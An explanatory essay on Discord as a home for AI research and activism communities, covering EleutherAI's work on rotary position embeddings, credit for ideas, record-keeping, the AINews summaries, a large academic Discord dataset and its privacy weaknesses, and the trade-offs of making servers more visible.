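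Forums on the open web can close too. The discussion about searching Discord began because r/malefashionadvice, a large Reddit forum, was still inaccessible in a protest over the prices Reddit charged third-party software. Its organizers were sending people to Discord to talk and to the newsletter site Substack to read its guides.

Members can also lose access to a server that still exists. Between May and July 2026, a bug in Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts, according to the OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026). The software mistook harmless pictures, such as spreadsheets and chessboards, for harmful content, and no person reviewed the decisions. Discord fixed the bug and began restoring the accounts. Members of research servers have particular reason to worry about such errors because they often post pictures of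 tables.

### Rotary embeddings, from chat to paper

Many leading language models now use a technique that EleutherAI's members discussed in 2021. Jianlin Su, a Chinese researcher, had introduced it in a blog post that March, and *Transformer Upgrade Path* (Su, 2021) called the model built on it RoFormer. EleutherAI tested the idea on more kinds of model and explained it in English.

The technique, called rotary position embedding, encodes each token's position in a text. Most language models are transformers, which compare tokens with one another to determine which ones matter for the next prediction. For each comparison, the model calculates the dot product of two lists of numbers, a "query" from one token and a "key" from the other. The result is large when the two lists point in similar directions. But the dot product doesn't depend on word order, so the model needs another way to distinguish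 "dog bites man" from "man bites dog."

GPT-3's developers had the model learn a separate set of numbers for every position. Su's method instead splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It then rotates the arrow by an amount that grows with the token's position. If the query's arrow starts at angle α and the key's at angle β, and each position adds a turn of θ, then the dot product for tokens at positions m and n is:

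q · k = |q| |k| cos(α − β + (m − n)θ)

The positions appear only as m − n, the distance between the two tokens. If each position adds 10 degrees, the arrows for tokens 3 and 5 turn by 30 and 50 degrees, a difference of 20. Those for tokens 103 and 105 turn by 1,030 and 1,050 degrees, still a difference of 20. So the same two words affect each other the same way wherever they appear, as long as they are equally far apart. In EleutherAI's code, the first pair of numbers turns by about 57 degrees per token and later pairs turn much more slowly, which lets the model distinguish both short and long distances.

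Su's posts were already popular with some language researchers in China. EleutherAI's members had read them by April 18, 2021, the date in their references. They published *Rotary Embeddings: A Relative Revolution* on April 20, according to the EleutherAI blog's index. interdb.jp's *17.2. Positional Encoding* gives the same date for the first version of the formal paper, *RoFormer*, by Su and several colleagues. That paper evaluated the method on classifying long texts, while EleutherAI tried it on models that predict text.

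In its post, EleutherAI compared rotary embeddings with GPT-3's method and one from T5, a Google model. The scores measure prediction error, so lower is better. They are comparable only within a column because the two sets of models were trained on different text.

| Method | Small models, after about 30 billion tokens | Larger models, after about 8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Learned positions, as in GPT-3 | 2.809 | 2.240 |
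| T5's relative positions | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| Rotary embeddings | 2.759 | 2.173 |

The larger models, with about 1.4 billion parameters, also learned roughly 30 percent faster with rotary embeddings than with GPT-3's method. The extra calculations slowed training by only 1 to 3 percent once the team optimized the code.

The post also preserves a little of the conversation behind it. When members first came across the idea, many asked how it differed from sinusoidal embeddings, an older method that also uses sines and cosines. The older method adds a number to each item in the list separately, while Su's multiplies the items in pairs.

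Other details stayed in the chat. The post lists eight authors but not what each did, so a reader can't tell who found Su's work or who suggested testing it. It says that smaller tests against three other methods also went well, but gives no figures for them. It also puts the small models at 125 million parameters in one place and 150 million in another. A member might be able to settle these questions by searching the server, if the messages are still there.

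EleutherAI gave readers one citation for Su's rotary embeddings and another for its own blog post, and later papers have mostly cited the first. By 2025 the LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models all used the technique, which *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) attributes to Su and his colleagues. EleutherAI's early tests are harder to see in the scientific record because researchers who use rotary embeddings don't need to cite them. But when EleutherAI later extended the technique, it could refer readers to the 2021 post for the mathematics instead of sending them to look through old chat messages.

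### Who gets credit for an idea?

When researchers discuss unfinished work in public, somebody else may publish it first. Phang and colleagues were especially worried about companies and wealthy university groups, which could run the decisive experiments sooner than volunteers. They responded by describing some findings on EleutherAI's blog and by citing their own tweets in papers. Their example is a 2021 tweet in which Stella Biderman imagines somebody asking whether rotary embeddings deserve EleutherAI's hype. A tweet makes a better citation than a chat message because any reader can open it and see the date.

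Phang and colleagues admitted that these steps were not always enough. But they did not describe a case of somebody taking an idea, so it is hard to say how much scooping harmed the group. Delays in publishing certainly gave rivals the chance to take ideas. Members developed the picture generator VQGAN-CLIP in spring 2021, but the paper did not appear at a conference until 2022. By then, EleutherAI joked, people had used the program a billion times.

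Copying a Discord message elsewhere sometimes preserves credit for an idea. In 2021, a member called jbuster noticed that asking for a "3d render" improved AI-generated pictures and suggested trying "unreal engine", the name of software for making video games. This worked because CLIP, the model that guided the pictures, was trained on captioned images from the web, and those with captions mentioning the software tended to look good. EleutherAI reproduced both jbuster's message and the first picture made this way, though credit under a pseudonym is less useful when applying for a job.

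More often, outsiders can't trace an idea back to Discord. Discussions on the server reached the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, only "indirectly," as EleutherAI put it, so readers of a post there can't tell which of its ideas began as a stranger's remark on Discord.

Publishing quickly has a drawback, because mistakes last too. EleutherAI's first blog post about GPT-NeoX-20B said that it did worse on standard tests than a smaller public model. The poor scores came from a bug that damaged the model when the team merged its parts into one file. The paper used the undamaged version, but people who had read the post kept asking why the results were so disappointing. If the claim had appeared only in a chat channel, it would probably have scrolled out of sight within a day.

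### Attempts to keep a record

EleutherAI's retrospectives are the best public record of its early conversations, but members picked the messages partly because they were funny. The 2021 post reports as fact what was evidently an April Fools' joke, that in early April the group became GooseAI and made a "Goose-Oriented Object Search Engine" its top priority. Less than a year later, CoreWeave and another company launched a real service at goose.ai, which EleutherAI's members said they had joked into existence. A historian with only the retrospectives would need some care to tell the joke from the real service. EleutherAI still writes public summaries, including the May 2026 account of its summer program.

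PauseAI keeps more systematic records, but mostly for its own use. Its leaders now record decisions in Notion rather than on Discord. Its website also lists Airtable, an online database, as its tool for managing teams, volunteers and responsibilities. New team leaders can therefore see what their predecessors agreed to do, but outsiders who want to know why PauseAI made a decision still depend on what it chooses to publish.

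For more than two years, the newsletter AINews used language models to summarize Discord servers about AI for people who had no time to read them. Its trial issue, *1688467441887 Discord Newsletter Test* (AINews, 2023), covered the server for Svelte, a tool for building websites, but by that November the newsletter had turned to AI servers. At the start of 2026 it was following 24 of them, and it counted 5,400 messages across 205 channels in one day (AINews, 2026). An issue covering March 5 to 9 drew on 27,779 messages, according to AINews.

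The summaries could be poor. AINews' *AI Discords Newsletter 11/28/2023* (2023) reported that someone was looking for recommended references, but not on what subject. Editors later chose among several machine-written versions, which may have helped. Even so, the issue for March 5 to 9 and the next one both listed the time saved for readers as 2,649 minutes, although the second left out Discord, apparently because nobody had updated the figure.

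AINews stopped covering Discord with its March 11, 2026 issue, Latent Space's *Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs launches with a $1B seed* (2026), which was introduced with the words "no more Discord." According to a note at the end of a June issue, Discord had shut down the newsletter's access "today", but the summaries had already been missing for three months, so AINews seems to have been repeating an old notice. The note gives no reason for Discord's decision. AINews was still publishing without Discord summaries in mid-July.

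AINews has lost access to the Discord conversations it summarized, but its past issues remain searchable on its website. The automated summaries on Discord's public pages could replace some of what AINews offered, but they would cover only servers in Discord's directory, and Discord, which blocked AINews, would control them.

### Two billion messages in a dataset

In November 2024, Aquino and colleagues at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil found 31,673 servers by searching Discord's directory for every combination of up to four letters and numbers. They picked one in ten at random. Between mid-December and early January, they downloaded every message in those servers' open channels through Discord's interface for outside programs.

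The researchers collected 2.05 billion messages from 4.74 million accounts on 3,167 servers, going back to Discord's launch in 2015. Bots wrote more than one in six of the messages. The researchers published the whole collection for anyone to download, hoping it would help people study how volunteers moderate their communities, how misinformation spreads and how people talk about mental health.

Aquino and colleagues did not ask the 4.74 million users for consent to collect their messages. They argue that the servers count as public under Discord's terms, which everyone accepts when signing up. EleutherAI's volunteers, who had left Discord out of the Pile partly over doubts about consent, had the better argument, because people can accept a company's terms without having thought about a stranger downloading years of their conversations. Deleting a message now also doesn't remove it from copies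 made in 2024.

The researchers tried to hide who was speaking by replacing usernames with invented ones and converting each account's ID number into a 12-character code. The same account always gets the same code, so researchers can follow one person's messages without knowing the name. But members of a server can look up one another's ID numbers. Unless the team mixed in a secret value, which it does not mention doing, someone who knows a person's ID number could work out the code and find all of that person's messages in the dataset. The files also identify the servers, so a member could paste a sentence from the dataset into Discord's search box and see who posted it. Aquino and colleagues acknowledge that no method guarantees anonymity.

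The collection probably includes some AI servers, but the paper does not identify them separately. The 40 most common keywords in the servers' descriptions include no AI terms. The most common is "gaming," and the closest to AI is "programming," at 1.17 percent. The last keyword on the list appears in 1.14 percent of descriptions, so any one AI keyword could describe at most about 36 of the servers. An AI server that was in the directory in November 2024 had a one in ten chance of being selected. Servers that had already closed or had never joined the directory could not be selected, so anyone who used the dataset to study AI communities would miss the ones that had failed by then.

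Other collections are narrower. DISCO, published in 2022, contains a year of conversations from four software-development communities and shows how programmers help one another. Aquino and colleagues mention earlier datasets on toxic language and on hate speech by teenagers. None of these was designed to cover AI research or activism, so a study of either would need its own sample and, preferably, the members' agreement.

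### Would the servers be better if outsiders could see more?

A message that EleutherAI later reprinted shows the candor that Phang and colleagues attributed partly to Discord's informal mood. A member, AI_WAIFU, proposed a way for an AI system to make decisions when it might be in a world with infinite stakes. The system would score each outcome on a scale from the worst to the best it could achieve in that world, so that infinite possibilities would not outweigh all the others. AI_WAIFU used counting catgirls as an example and admitted to having proved nothing. Few people would submit an idea to a journal in that form, but other members could still debate it.

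The Discord server run by fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, has a golden rule that members should try to impress others with their desire to learn and to help, not with their knowledge (Willison, 2024). A beginner may find it easier to ask a basic question there if it won't come up years later when an employer searches for their name.

Rivals, employers and journalists could all join EleutherAI's server and read along, so secrecy can't be the main reason for members' candor. Members were protected because few outsiders bothered to look, and those who did would have had to read through a great deal of chat. This protection is weakening. Researchers have shown that they can copy thousands of servers in a few weeks, and a language model can search the copies for whatever a reader wants to know.

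Low visibility also makes things harder for outsiders. Newcomers ask questions that somebody answered years ago, historians have to rely on whatever members thought worth reprinting, and journalists need sources inside. 404 Media relied on members who would speak only anonymously to learn that an Anthropic executive who helped moderate a server for gay gamers had overridden a vote to confine the company's chatbot to its own channel. Readers can't see the vote or the argument for themselves, so they have little way to judge whether the members were fair to the executive.

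Losing or hiding Discord messages does more harm when they concern a campaign than when they concern mathematics. A group that lobbies governments asks for public trust, and outsiders may reasonably want to know how it makes decisions and handles threats. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, nearly everything the public learned about the suspect's time on PauseAI's server came from PauseAI, which had to stop one of its moderators from deleting the suspect's messages.

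Publishing every channel would be a poor solution, because members would move their frank conversations to private chats, where even other members couldn't read them. Groups can instead publish what other people rely on, such as experimental results, answers to common questions, and decisions with the reasons for them. Discord's new web pages make part of this easier, since administrators can leave a help channel visible to search engines and withdraw a joke channel. Groups would still have to keep their own copies, because the public pages depend on Discord just as the chat does.
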